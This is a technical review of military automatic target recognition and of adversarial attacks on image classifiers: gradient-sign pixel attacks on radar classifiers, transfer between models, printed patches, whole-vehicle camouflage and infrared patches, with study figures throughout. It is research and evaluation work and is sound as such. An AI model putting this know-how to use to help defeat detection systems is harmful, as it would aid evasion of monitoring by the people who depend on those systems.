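When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the early models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks, Manson says in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*. American staff gathered more satellite images and had the models retrained overnight, partly on images of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and the software began to detect objects.

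Bloomberg's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project* (2024), a podcast episode about Manson's reporting, reports that soldiers in the XVIII Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank about 84% of the time, while Maven was closer to 60%. Experts told Manson that Maven's figure could drop as low as 30% when there was snow or cloud in the image, or when the software was searching for a new type of object. The episode does not give a separate figure for each of these three conditions.

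It also doesn't report how many images the comparison used, how long the soldiers had for each one, or how many false alarms the soldiers and the software raised. Still, if trained soldiers get about one tank in six wrong, some of the images are probably too poor for anybody to get right, and no software will reach 99% on the whole set.

Software that is less accurate than a soldier who is right 84% of the time may still be worth having, because it can search images that no one has time to open. Mark Munsell, the NGA official who oversaw Maven at the time, told Manson that its biggest advantage was the number of images it could process.

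NGA now says it has improved Maven's models to "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". It gives no figures and does not name the objects, the sensors or the people it compared the models with. When The Cipher Brief asked Vice Admiral Whitworth, then the agency's director, about progress with AI, he said the best measure was how quickly the models ran. He said that latency, the time between an object's appearance and its detection (Defense One, 2025), had improved by 80% in a year. That improvement does not show that the models became more accurate.

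NGA's claim could still be true. The 60% figure is at least two and a half years old, and vision models have improved much since then. A model could also beat people at finding ships on open water in clear weather but do far worse than them at finding tanks in snow. Whitworth illustrated the difficulty of the general task by comparing it with an automatic passport gate, where a face fills about 80% of the picture. The objects his agency looks for fill about 0.02%, and their owners are often trying to hide them. In August 2024 the agency launched a pilot scheme to accredit vision models, which DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) says was meant to set a standard for assessing their reliability. Results from that scheme, broken down by object and weather, would be the natural evidence for the claim.

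Progress seems slower on the drones themselves. Manson (in Bateman and Manson) reports that automatic target recognition has not been successful on the autonomous drones she investigated. Developers adapted Maven's models to recognise Chinese destroyers, and the models sometimes succeeded. She attributes much of the failure to late deliveries, infighting and the difficulty of fitting the software to many kinds of drone, so her account is only partly evidence about accuracy.

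### Right 25% of the time and 90% confident

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* is the original account of a test that Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described in December 2021. An experimental target recognition program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile, which the sensor viewed at an oblique angle. When the program then received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right perhaps 25% of the time.

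Simpson worried more about the program's confidence. "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time," he said, and he blamed the training data. He may have meant that the program's average confidence score was 90%, or that it was confident about 90% of its answers. On the second reading, at least 65 of every 100 answers must have been both confident and wrong, because only 25 were right. The article does not give the number of images or describe the model. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so we can't tell from the test which change lowered the accuracy.

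Simpson was describing a failure of calibration. A model is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right, so about 90% of the answers it scores at 0.9 should be correct. To check this, testers run the model on labelled images, group its answers by confidence score, and measure the gap in each group between the average score and the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of each group. If Simpson's program gave every answer a score of 0.9, its error was 0.65.

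Calibration is separate from accuracy. A program that was right only a quarter of the time but gave scores near 0.25 would be inaccurate but well calibrated. Hardly any of its answers would pass a threshold of 0.8, and its users would soon notice that something was wrong. If the same program gave scores near 0.9, nearly all of its mistakes would reach the analyst with high confidence scores.

Engineers can correct overconfidence by dividing all the class scores by a constant before the softmax step, a method called temperature scaling. The image chip that scored 4 for "tank", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "clutter" gave "tank" a share of 0.84. Dividing the scores by 2 lowers that share to 0.63. "Tank" still comes first, so the model makes the same number of mistakes as before.

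Engineers have to choose the constant using labelled images, and it suits only similar images. Suppose they had calibrated Shaya's network on open ground, where it was right 96.8% of the time. In the new scenes it was right 22.8% of the time. Its scores might well have been lower there, but the method would not have ensured that they fell as far as the accuracy did. Shaya calls the errors on poorly covered vehicles "confident", but reports only the labels the network chose, not its scores.

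Shaya proposes a check that uses the viewing angle instead of the scores. A military system usually has data on the angle from which it took an image. It can compare that angle with those in its training images for each type of vehicle, and pass the image to an analyst if the gap is large. A check like this would probably have caught the Air Force program's change from an oblique view to a near-vertical one.

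### Training on simulated images

More pictures from above would have helped Simpson's program, but some pictures are very hard to get. Pedestrians are much easier to photograph from every side than Russian or Chinese surface-to-air missiles, according to the Defense One article. Researchers have therefore turned to simulation. A radar simulator starts from a 3D model of a vehicle, gives each surface a reflectivity and calculates the echoes for any angle. The label is always correct because the operator chose the vehicle.

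In the most encouraging result, Inkawhich and colleagues trained networks only on simulated radar images and reached almost 95% accuracy on measured ones. They used SAMPLE, a public dataset that pairs each simulated image with a measured one. But Camus and colleagues argued in 2022 that SAMPLE makes the task far too easy. Its makers used 3D models of the actual vehicles in MSTAR and configured them using notes and photographs from the original collection. They covered only the directions between 10° and 80°, which leaves out views from the front, the side and the rear. They also shifted each measured image until the vehicle lined up with the one in the matching simulated image. To do that, they had to know which vehicle was in the image, which is what the network is supposed to work out.

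Camus and colleagues tried the same methods with 3D models from the internet, and tested the networks on MSTAR images from all directions. The 3D models contained mistakes that an intelligence agency might make about a foreign vehicle. The truck was 40 cm too long, the bulldozer's blade was in the wrong position and some of the turrets pointed the wrong way. The method that had produced the best single network on SAMPLE, which scored 91%, now scored 20%. Training on randomly shifted images raised this to 31%. The training runs had looked normal, so only testing on measured images revealed the problem.

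Even SAMPLE's own 95% score fell to 66% in a slightly less favourable, more realistic test, according to Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*.

The methods have improved since then. In 2022 the team reached 75% on MSTAR by randomly varying the simulated images during training and adding small changes designed to mislead the network. In 2026, with a faster simulator called Salsa, it reached 87%. Much of the recent gain came from simulating the radar pulses that bounce between the vehicle and the ground before they return. A network trained without these echoes scored 78%. Adding them raised the score to 79% for perfectly flat ground and to between 82% and 86% for rough ground, depending on the roughness. The final networks trained on a mix of nine kinds of ground, so the team did not have to guess which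 kind the real vehicles had stood on.

A score of 87% is in one way better evidence than one of 99%, because these networks trained on random simulated clutter. They could not have learned which part of the MSTAR site went with which tank, so they must have based most of their answers on the vehicles and their shadows.

The test was still easy in other respects. The simulated depression angles were within three degrees of the real ones, and all the real vehicles probably stood on the same field. Most of the team also works for Scalian, the company behind the simulator. In principle, simulation could supply the angles and surroundings that measured datasets lack. A harder test would be to simulate ATRNet-STAR's vehicles, train a network on the simulated images and test it on the measured factory and woodland images, on which networks trained on real radar data did badly.

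## Why can a small change to an image flip the answer?

The failures described so far were accidental, but an opponent can also cause them on purpose by calculating which small changes to the pixels will do the most damage to a network's answer. The altered image, called an adversarial example, may look the same as the original to a person. In *Adversarial attack on GNN-based SAR image classifier*, Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023) cut a classifier's accuracy on MSTAR from 99.09% to 11.79% by changing each pixel by less than three grey levels out of 255.

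### The attacker's problem

Attacking a network uses the same calculation as training it. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it. Backpropagation can calculate how a tiny change to a pixel affects the loss as easily as it can for a weight.

With no limit on the change, the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could replace the picture of a tank with one of a truck. Researchers therefore set a limit, ε, on how far any pixel may move. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *SRAW-Attack*, a study of radar classifiers, state the problem in its usual form:

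maximise L(f(x′), y), subject to |x′ − x| ≤ ε at every pixel

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, f is the network, y is the correct label and L is the loss. Pixel values usually run from 0 for black to 1 for white. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels, so a limit of 1/255 lets each pixel change by at most one level.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an approximate solution that takes a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

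x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

The gradient contains one number for each pixel, which is positive if brightening that pixel would raise the loss and negative if darkening it would. The method changes every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, even if the pixel has little influence. The limit applies to each pixel separately, so changing one pixel less would not allow a larger change to another.

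A common refinement, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and keeping every pixel within ε of its original value. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer can lower the loss for that answer instead of raising the loss for the right one. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Convolutional Neural Network-based Image Recognition Models*, used this approach to make a CNN label a BTR-70 troop carrier as a ZIL-131 truck.

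The wrong answers often come with high confidence scores. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a CNN trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong labels. Rejecting answers with confidence below 80% would have stopped few of those errors.

### How small changes add up

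The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose the total is the score for "tank" minus the score for "truck". A 128 × 128 MSTAR chip has 16,384 pixels. Suppose also that the weights have an average size of 0.01 and that an attacker changes each pixel by 0.01, or about two and a half grey levels.

If every change has the sign that lowers the lead, each pixel lowers it by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 on average, and all 16,384 pixels together lower it by 1.64. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel. For weights of equal size, the total is then typically about 0.0001 × √16,384, or 0.013. Choosing the signs therefore makes the change 128 times as effective, which is the square root of the number of pixels. In an image with four times as many pixels, the effect would quadruple with chosen signs but only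 double with random ones.

The chip in the earlier softmax example scored 4 for "tank" and 2 for "truck", a lead of 2. In this linear model, an aligned change of about three grey levels per pixel would erase that lead. Random changes would have to move each pixel by about 1.56 to have a typical effect of 2, and the whole range from black to white is only 1.

Sun and colleagues report that deep networks tolerate random noise to some extent but are extremely vulnerable to adversarial changes, so a test with random noise is a poor guide to how well a model will withstand an attack. Adding random noise to the training images doesn't help much either. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this for a network that classifies handwritten digits, its error rate on adversarial examples fell only from 89.4% to 86.2%.

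### Why are networks so sensitive?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a deep network is close enough to linear for the same arithmetic to apply, even though replacing negative numbers with zero between layers makes it non-linear. Designers choose nearly linear components because they make networks easier to train. When the researchers moved an image of a digit steadily in the gradient-sign direction, the class scores changed almost linearly, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of ε. This counted against an earlier suspicion that adversarial examples came from extreme non-linearity and occupied tiny, scattered pockets.

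Near-linearity also explains why attacks are so easy to find. According to the theoretical study *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022), a well-known argument from high-dimensional geometry explains why adversarial examples are everywhere, but not why a method as simple as the gradient-sign step finds them.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the assumption more strictly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and they found a way to locate every join along a straight line between two images. The gradient-sign direction crossed more pieces than a random direction did, the opposite of what the linear explanation assumes. Networks trained with a protective method called DiffAI were more linear than ordinary ones, so linearity alone can't be what makes a network vulnerable. But the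 effects of many pixels can still add up across several pieces if the slopes stay roughly similar, so the linear example remains a reasonable guide to why the number of pixels matters.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks learn to respond to patterns people can't see because those patterns carry real information about the label. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if a small, well-chosen change to the image can destroy or reverse that correlation. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

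"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether the small changes that fool a network contain patterns useful for identifying objects. Each training photograph in CIFAR-10 was altered slightly so that a standard network mislabelled it, and was then relabelled to match the network's mistake. A photograph of a dog might now be labelled "cat", although people would still see a dog. A new network trained on these relabelled photographs was right 63.3% of the time on ordinary photographs with correct labels, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% after normal training. The invisible alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to identify the objects named in the new labels, such as cats.

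In that version, the researchers chose the wrong labels at random. In a harsher version, they gave every class a fixed wrong label, so that all dogs might be labelled as cats. The visible features were then consistently paired with the wrong label during training, yet the network still classified 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both tests and got 62.0% and 33.4%. Then, following an earlier experiment by Preetum Nakkiran, they made alterations that fooled one network but not a group of others with the same design and different random starting weights. Networks trained on these images scored 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing. These alterations exploited quirks of one set of weights, which Crawford and colleagues call adversarial bugs.

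The bugs were also fragile. When the researchers flipped, cropped or slightly rotated the images and varied their colours, the network returned to the correct label for 85.7% of the images with bugs, but for only 4.5% of ordinary adversarial examples. Bugs mattered most when the permitted change was small. About a third of the successful attacks had little effect on the other networks at a limit of 3/255, compared with almost none at 8/255.

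Other researchers have studied superposition, in which a network stores features that overlap. A layer that outputs 512 numbers can represent more than 512 features only if some of them overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This usually does little harm because few features are active in an ordinary image. But an attacker can activate many at once, and the small effects add up, much as they do across pixels in the linear example.

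Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built small networks in which they could control the overlap between features, known as superposition. A standard search found attacks that closely matched those they had calculated from the overlap, with a similarity of at least 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can be vulnerable without it. A radar classifier for ten vehicle types has little need to overlap them in its last layer, though its earlier layers may still hold many overlapping features.

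Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images, reduces superposition in toy networks. They could measure superposition only indirectly in a CNN for photographs, but the evidence suggested a reduction there too. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, linked this reduction to the account by Ilyas and colleagues. In a toy network with 30 robust features and 70 non-robust ones, adversarial training discarded all the non-robust features and kept all the robust ones. This result follows partly from the test's design, because Elimadi made the non-robust features 30 times weaker than the robust ones, and a change of a given size swamps a weak feature more easily.

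Gorton and Lewis write that no explanation is widely accepted, and Elimadi still treats the question as open. But the experiments with relabelled photographs settle one dispute by showing that some adversarial examples exploit patterns that really predict the label, while others exploit faults in a single model. It is less clear how radar attacks divide between the two, because these experiments used photographs and synthetic data.

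### Digital attacks on radar classifiers

A digital attack alters the image file, whereas a physical attack alters the scene before the sensor records it. Ye and colleagues attacked a graph neural network, which treats an image as a set of points joined by links and passes information along the links. They used the one-step method on 2,425 MSTAR test images, and the model's accuracy fell to little better than guessing. The weakness is therefore not confined to CNNs.

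Zhang and colleagues attacked eight other networks, six CNNs and two transformers, that scored between 96.2% and 99.7% on unaltered MSTAR images. They counted an attack as a success only if the network had classified the image correctly before it was altered. The one-step method succeeded about 73% of the time against the transformers and about 69% against the CNNs, so replacing a CNN with a transformer would not have removed the problem.

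Zhang and colleagues don't state the pixel limit they used, but they report how closely the altered images matched the originals. By the usual formula, their figure for the one-step attack implies a typical change of about 7/255.

They also designed an attack that bends the image instead of adding a pattern to it. The attack shifts nine control points and stretches the picture smoothly between them. The centre, where the vehicle is, can move less than the surrounding background. This exploits the networks' reliance on the ground around the vehicle.

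| Model attacked | Attack | Typical change per pixel | Result on MSTAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network (Ye and colleagues) | One step | Less than 3/255 | Accuracy fell from 99.09% to 11.79% |
| Eight networks (Zhang and colleagues) | One step | About 7/255, inferred | 69.75% of attacks succeeded |
| The same eight | Many steps | About 7/255, inferred | 72.95% succeeded |
| The same eight | Bending the image | About 8/255, inferred | 78.62% succeeded |

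Taking many steps instead of one added only about three percentage points, so most of the damage came from knowing the right direction. Zhang and colleagues argue that attacks on radar images generally need more visible changes than attacks on photographs. The graph network failed under a smaller change than the one they seem to have used, so the size needed probably varies a lot with the model and how its designers scale pixel values.

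### When the attacker cannot see the model

All the results in the table come from white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's weights and can calculate its gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the weights. They may instead submit many images and learn from the model's answers, or they may train a substitute, called a surrogate model, calculate a change that fools it, and use the same change against the real model. The second method depends on transfer, which means that an attack made for one model also works against a different one.

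An adversarial example made for one network can also fool another. This transfer seems to happen because models trained on similar data learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues altered images to fool one network, gave them the wrong labels, and trained five other network designs on them. The first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images. In synthetic tests by Stevinson and colleagues, the transfer rate rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangement of features in different networks became more alike.

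In radar images, whether a change that fools one network also fools others depends heavily on which pixels the attacker changes. Kim, Han and colleagues calculated changes that fooled one CNN on MSTAR images and tried them on seven others (*Transferability Analysis of Adversarial Examples in CNN-based SAR Image Classification*, 2025). On average across four attack methods, changes to the background alone fooled the other networks 33.32% of the time, compared with 8.64% for changes to the vehicle's shadow and 4.88% for changes to the vehicle itself.

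Kim and colleagues suggest that an attack on the vehicle fits the surrogate too closely. Region size probably matters too, because the background covers most of an MSTAR chip and, in the linear example, the effect grows with the number of pixels changed. However, the researchers did not compare regions of equal area. The eight CNNs may also have learned the same background cues, since they all trained on MSTAR.

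The benefit of changing every pixel also depended heavily on the attack method. With the one-step method and its many-step version, both limited to 8/255, changing every pixel raised the transfer rate by about 61 percentage points compared with changing the vehicle alone. With two methods that search for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, the gain was only about two points. A change that barely fools one network may easily fail to fool another, and Crawford and colleagues found that the smallest changes were the most likely to exploit faults specific to one model.

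Lemeire and colleagues, who simulated radar reflectors placed around a vehicle, also found that transfer varied from model to model. Attacks designed on one small radar CNN fooled AlexNet, an older CNN, 76.9% of the time, more often than attacks designed on AlexNet itself. Attacks designed on other surrogates did worse against models they had not been designed for, and MobileNetV2, a compact network, was fooled least often. An attacker who can't test the real system would have trouble predicting how well an attack would transfer to it.

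These experiments probably overstate the attacker's success, because the surrogate and the target usually learn from the same public images. An opponent is unlikely to have the images used to train a classified model, but it can train a surrogate on photographs or radar images of its own vehicles. Measuring how well attacks transfer between models trained on separately collected military images would be more useful than another result on MSTAR.

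### Access to the image file

The digital attacks on MSTAR changed numbers in a file after the sensor had recorded the scene. To do the same to a military system, an opponent would have to break into the sensor, the data link or a computer that processes the image before the classifier. Someone with that much access could also delete the image or replace it with an old one. A small alteration would be harder to notice, especially in triage, because an analyst would be unlikely to open an image in which the software had missed a tank. Anyone who did open it would see an ordinary picture.

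An opponent without access to the image file has to alter the scene itself, for example with printed patterns or radar reflectors, which gives much less control. The gradient-sign method sets every pixel separately for one known image, but a vehicle's crew doesn't know the exact angle or distance from which the next image will be taken. Zhang and colleagues write that producing their bending attack physically "remains challenging". Kim and colleagues describe the vehicle as the only part of the scene that an attacker can physically alter in the required way, but changes to the vehicle transferred least.

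## Can patterns, paint or decoys fool a model that sees through a camera?

They can, but outdoor tests have given conflicting results on how easily. In one test, printed patches cut a car detector's scores by 25% to 80% at distances of 40 to 60 metres. In another, patches that had worked when tested on a computer had no effect in any frame of drone video. Russia has laid tyres on its bombers and painted fake bombers on the tarmac. These measures require no knowledge of a particular model, but public accounts of them include no test of how well they work.

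### What a printed pattern has to survive

An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern designed to mislead a model. The digital attacks on MSTAR changed every pixel by a few grey levels. A patch changes only the pixels it covers, but it can change them completely because the attacker isn't trying to make it invisible. Making a patch work is difficult because several things alter the pattern before it reaches the model.

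Printing changes a pattern's colours before a camera sees it. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed a chart of 216 colours and scanned the result. The printed colours were about 46% less vivid than intended. Outdoors, light and dirt change the colours again. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, filmed a Jeep in the California desert, where the sun glared off the bodywork and the wheels threw up dust.

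Angle and distance also affect how much of a patch the camera captures. A flat patch on a roof looks half as deep from 60° off the vertical, and a third as deep from 70°. A two-metre decal is about 36 pixels across in an image with 5.6 cm pixels, but fewer than seven across in a satellite image with 30 cm pixels. Detail finer than a pixel blurs into an average, so most of the attacker's pattern may be lost before the image reaches the model.

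Attackers try to make a pattern work under varied viewing conditions by designing it over many simulated views. A program pastes the current pattern into a photograph, varies its size, rotation and brightness at random, and runs the detector. It then uses the gradient of the detector's score to adjust the pattern's colours so that the score falls, and repeats this with many other photographs. The resulting pattern works moderately well on average, rather than perfectly in one picture.

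This compromise makes the attack much weaker. Shrestha and colleagues tested it on simulated images with a segmentation model, which labels every pixel as vehicle, road and so on. When they designed a separate patch for each of 24 images, the attack succeeded on all 24, and the model missed 47% of the vehicle pixels outside the patch. A single patch designed for all vehicles and views succeeded on 14 images, and the model missed only 6.5% of those pixels. When that patch also had to be printable, the figures fell to ten images and 3%.

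### Patches on and around cars

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, trained YOLOv3, a CNN detector from 2018, to find cars in aerial photographs, then attacked it with adversarial patches, using white-box access. They designed the patches to lower the objectness score that YOLOv3 gives each box, which is its estimate of how likely the box is to contain any object. They also tried random patterns in the same positions.

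| Patch added to the digital image | Average cut in objectness score | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.2% |
| Random, on the roof | 29.1% | 20.0% |
| Optimised, on the roof | 72.6% | 6.0% |
| Random, around the car | 20.7% | 27.3% |
| Optimised, around the car | 85.5% | 7.5% |

Patches around the car did best by the measure Woo and Lee emphasise, with a cut of 85.51%. They conclude that the optimised patterns, rather than the mere presence of a patch, caused most of the damage. The objectness scores support this, but mean average precision doesn't. A random pattern on the roof lowered mean average precision by 36 points, compared with 50 for an optimised one. The drops for patterns around the car were 29 and 49 points. Mean average precision also falls when the model makes false detections or places boxes badly, which any large pattern might cause.

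The order reversed once the patches were printed, and those on the roof did better. Woo and Lee credit their table of printed results to Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, and repeat all eleven of their values. The numbers of video frames also match, so the two papers provide evidence from only one outdoor experiment.

In that experiment, Du and colleagues filmed three cars from a tenth-floor balcony 40 m above a side street and from a drone 60 m above a car park. In the street, roof patches cut the objectness scores by 66% to 80%, while patches around the car cut them by 57% for one car and 25% for another. Woo and Lee suggest that a roof patch works better because it moves with the car. A pattern on the ground has to line up with the car, and small errors of position or angle can spoil its effect.

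Lowering the detector's score hides a car only if the score falls below the detection threshold. If a car normally scores 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, a 75% cut lowers the score to about 0.23 and the detector misses the car, but a 25% cut lowers it to about 0.68 and the detector still detects it.

Du and colleagues report no test of a printed patch with a random pattern, so some of the effect may come from covering the roof with a large sheet of paper. Their digital tests did include random patches, which allows a rough comparison. In the street, digital random patches on the roof cut the scores by 29%, much less than the printed optimised patches did, so the optimised patterns probably mattered. In the car park, digital random patches cut the scores by 51%, and the printed optimised patches cut them by 25%, 49% and 79% for the three cars. For two of those cars, the optimised pattern therefore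 did no better outdoors than a random one did digitally.

The attackers in this experiment also had unusual advantages. They knew the model completely, and they designed the patches using photographs of the same street and car park, taken from the same heights. An opponent could photograph its own base from above but would have to guess which model and camera it faced.

### A desert test in which nothing worked

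Hartnett and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, gave their attackers less help. They used public aerial and satellite photographs and images from an earlier drone project to design patches against four versions of Faster R-CNN, another CNN detector. The patches were meant to create false detections and draw the model's detections away from real objects. In tests on a computer, one of the best patches cut a detector's mean average precision from 0.71 to 0.02, while a random patch of the same size left it at 0.71.

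The researchers then printed patches up to 1.2 m square, put them on the Jeep's roof and along its route, and filmed 22 video sequences, mostly from about 120 m up. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. The same patches produced many false detections in close-up phone photographs, so printing alone did not cause the failure.

Hartnett and colleagues suspect that the main problem was size. They had designed some patches on satellite photographs at a scale where each would have covered a square 48 m wide, about 40 times the width of the printed version. The attack was very sensitive to changes in size. In one digital example, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its original size eliminated the effect. They designed only one patch to work over a range of sizes, and it did no better.

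They concluded that earlier work may have overstated the real threat, though they did not claim that every physical attack would fail. Their test was limited because they used a single attack method, judged some results by eye and trained the detectors with few resources on images that only loosely resembled the desert.

Differences in test conditions may help explain why Du and colleagues got a different result. They simulated each patch at roughly its true size, on photographs of the place where they would use it, and filmed it from at most half the height used in the other experiment. The two experiments suggest that a printed patch can work when the attacker knows the model and the viewing conditions well, but can fail completely when conditions differ from those it was designed for. Neither experiment tested a patch against a military detector unknown to the attacker, which is the case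 that matters most for this report.

Hartnett and colleagues also argue that an adversarial patch is a serious threat only if it works at least as well as ordinary camouflage or a decoy. For example, someone who wants to defeat a stop-sign detector can put a bag over the sign. None of these outdoor tests compared a patch with a tarpaulin or a camouflage net.

### What size-matched controls reveal

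Shrestha and colleagues rendered ten civilian vehicles in a virtual city, designed roof decals on seven of them and tested the decals on the other three, a box truck and two pickups, in 2,534 views. They had white-box access to one detector and one segmentation model, and tried the same decals on nine other models. They counted an attack as a success only if the model found the vehicle without the decal and missed it with the decal. For every success rate, they used a size-matched control, a pattern of the same size as the attack but with no optimised content.

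The results for the four detectors, with decals not limited to the printer's colours, were as follows.

| Detector | Success with optimised decal | Success with plain decal | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet (white-box) | 0.053 | 0.034 | 0.019 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.032 | 0.011 | 0.021 |
| FCOS | 0.068 | 0.049 | 0.019 |
| YOLOv8n | 0.063 | 0.037 | 0.026 |

No detector showed a net effect above 0.026, or about one extra miss in 38 vehicles. A plain decal, with no attack in it, accounted for between a third and nearly three quarters of the successes. When the optimised decal used only colours that the printer could reproduce, the plain decal accounted for about nine tenths of the successes against FCOS. Reporting only the "optimised" column would therefore attribute to the attack misses that any sticker could cause.

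Segmentation models were easier to fool. With printable colours, the net effect on six of them ranged from 0.017 to 0.596. The highest figure was for a model that had initially found only 27% of the vehicles. The net effect was 0.127 for SegFormer-B0, the model the attackers had full access to. A seventh model, which looks for whatever the user describes in words, failed on about a third of the vehicles it had found when they carried only the plain decal.

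Attacks on SegFormer-B0 succeeded much less often from farther away. When the camera looked almost straight down, the success rate was 0.691 at 19 to 30 m, 0.182 at 30 to 40 m, 0.067 at 40 to 50 m and 0.036 (two successes in 55) at 50 to 63 m. Over all heights, the rate also fell as the camera tilted away from the vertical, from 0.289 within 10° to zero beyond 60°.

These heights can't be treated as safe distances for military cameras, because the virtual camera had a fixed, wide-angle lens. With that lens, the typical visible area of a vehicle shrank from 5,455 pixels at 20 m to 694 at 60 m. A drone flying much higher with a long lens could record the vehicle and the decal in as much detail as a low-flying one. That detail might make its detector easier to fool than a blurred image would, but it would also give the detector and the analyst more information about the vehicle.

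For the physical test, Shrestha and colleagues stuck printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them close enough that each filled about as much of the image as a real vehicle would from a drone. RetinaNet found the vehicle in all 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range of heights. With so few pairs, the decals' true success rate could still be as high as 0.133, so the test can't rule out the simulated rate of 0.121. The pairs also came from only seven camera positions, so they are weaker evidence than 21 separate trials would be. One decal did hide the vehicle in a photograph that corresponded to a height below the simulated range.

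Shrestha and colleagues say that nobody should cite the 0.133 limit for full-size vehicles outdoors. They also count Hartnett and colleagues and Woo and Lee as two independent studies that reach the same conclusion. But the printed results in Woo and Lee come from Du and colleagues, who reported that the attack worked, so only the desert test by Hartnett and colleagues supports Shrestha and colleagues.

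It is unclear why Woo and Lee's digital patches reduced a detector's performance so much more than these decals did. Shrestha and colleagues used different detectors, tested the decals on vehicles the attacker had not designed them for, and required them to resemble ordinary cargo markings. Such requirements can make attacks less effective. In one comparison of attacks on SegFormer-B0, imposing the full set of requirements, including printable colours and no very fine detail, cut the success rate from 0.042 to 0.001.

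### Painting the whole vehicle

Camouflage that covers a whole vehicle gives an attacker more surface to alter than a patch does, and it can look less strange to a person. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) worked with the US Army Research Laboratory on a method intended to deceive both the detector and the person, described in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*. An image generator repaints the vehicle in a photograph to match its surroundings while keeping its shape. Further training then adjusts the paint to lower a detector's score.

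Camouflage that matched the ground immediately around each car cut the average precision of Faster R-CNN from 98.3% to 18.3% on aerial photographs of cars in New Zealand. However, a real vehicle would need new paint whenever it moved. Camouflage that imitated something common in that kind of scene, such as trees or grass, was more practical and still cut the figure to 27.5%. Two earlier patch methods, tested on the same images, left average precision at 89.2% and 96.5%.

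The camouflage also worked against models it was not designed for. Versions made for Faster R-CNN cut the average precision of ViTDet, a transformer detector, from 97.8% to 33.7%, and that of YOLOv8 from 95.4% to 19.3%. When language models that accept images were asked whether a picture contained a vehicle, the camouflage cut their accuracy from 96.3% to 10.7%. An army therefore could not rely on a second, different model to catch what the first one missed.

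These results still come mostly from edited photographs. The generator made a new pattern for each picture, whereas a real vehicle has the same paint at every angle and time of day. The headline figures also combine the effects of ordinary blending and of adjustments aimed at the detector, so they don't show how much better this method is than good conventional camouflage. Fang and colleagues tested the patterns physically by projecting them onto 3D-printed models and photographing them with a phone. They report a clear drop in the detector's confidence, but these conditions are very different from those of a painted vehicle outdoors in bad weather.

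Other researchers design the paint on a three-dimensional model to make one pattern that works from all sides. In *R-PGA*, a study focused on self-driving cars, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) write that existing patterns of this kind become unreliable when the light or the viewing angle changes. They blame crude simulations of light and materials, and optimisation for the average view, which can produce a pattern that still fails from particular views. Their method searches for those views and improves the pattern there. In physical tests it lowered the detector's average precision by about six points more than the best earlier method did, a modest gain.

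### Infrared cameras

All these measurements come from visible-light images. Infrared cameras record heat, so a pattern of printed colours may not show up in their images at all. *AdvDyn* (2026), a study of infrared attacks, calls visible-light methods ineffective against infrared sensors. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) adds that hot or cold materials can't directly reproduce the fine textures that visible-light patches depend on.

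An infrared patch has to change the thermal image instead. The one in *AdvDyn* relies on emissivity, or how strongly a material radiates at a given temperature, so two equally warm materials can look different to the camera. An attacker trying to fool a drone with both kinds of camera would need a pattern that worked in both, or would have to hope that the software relied on only one.

### Tyres, silhouettes and decoys in war

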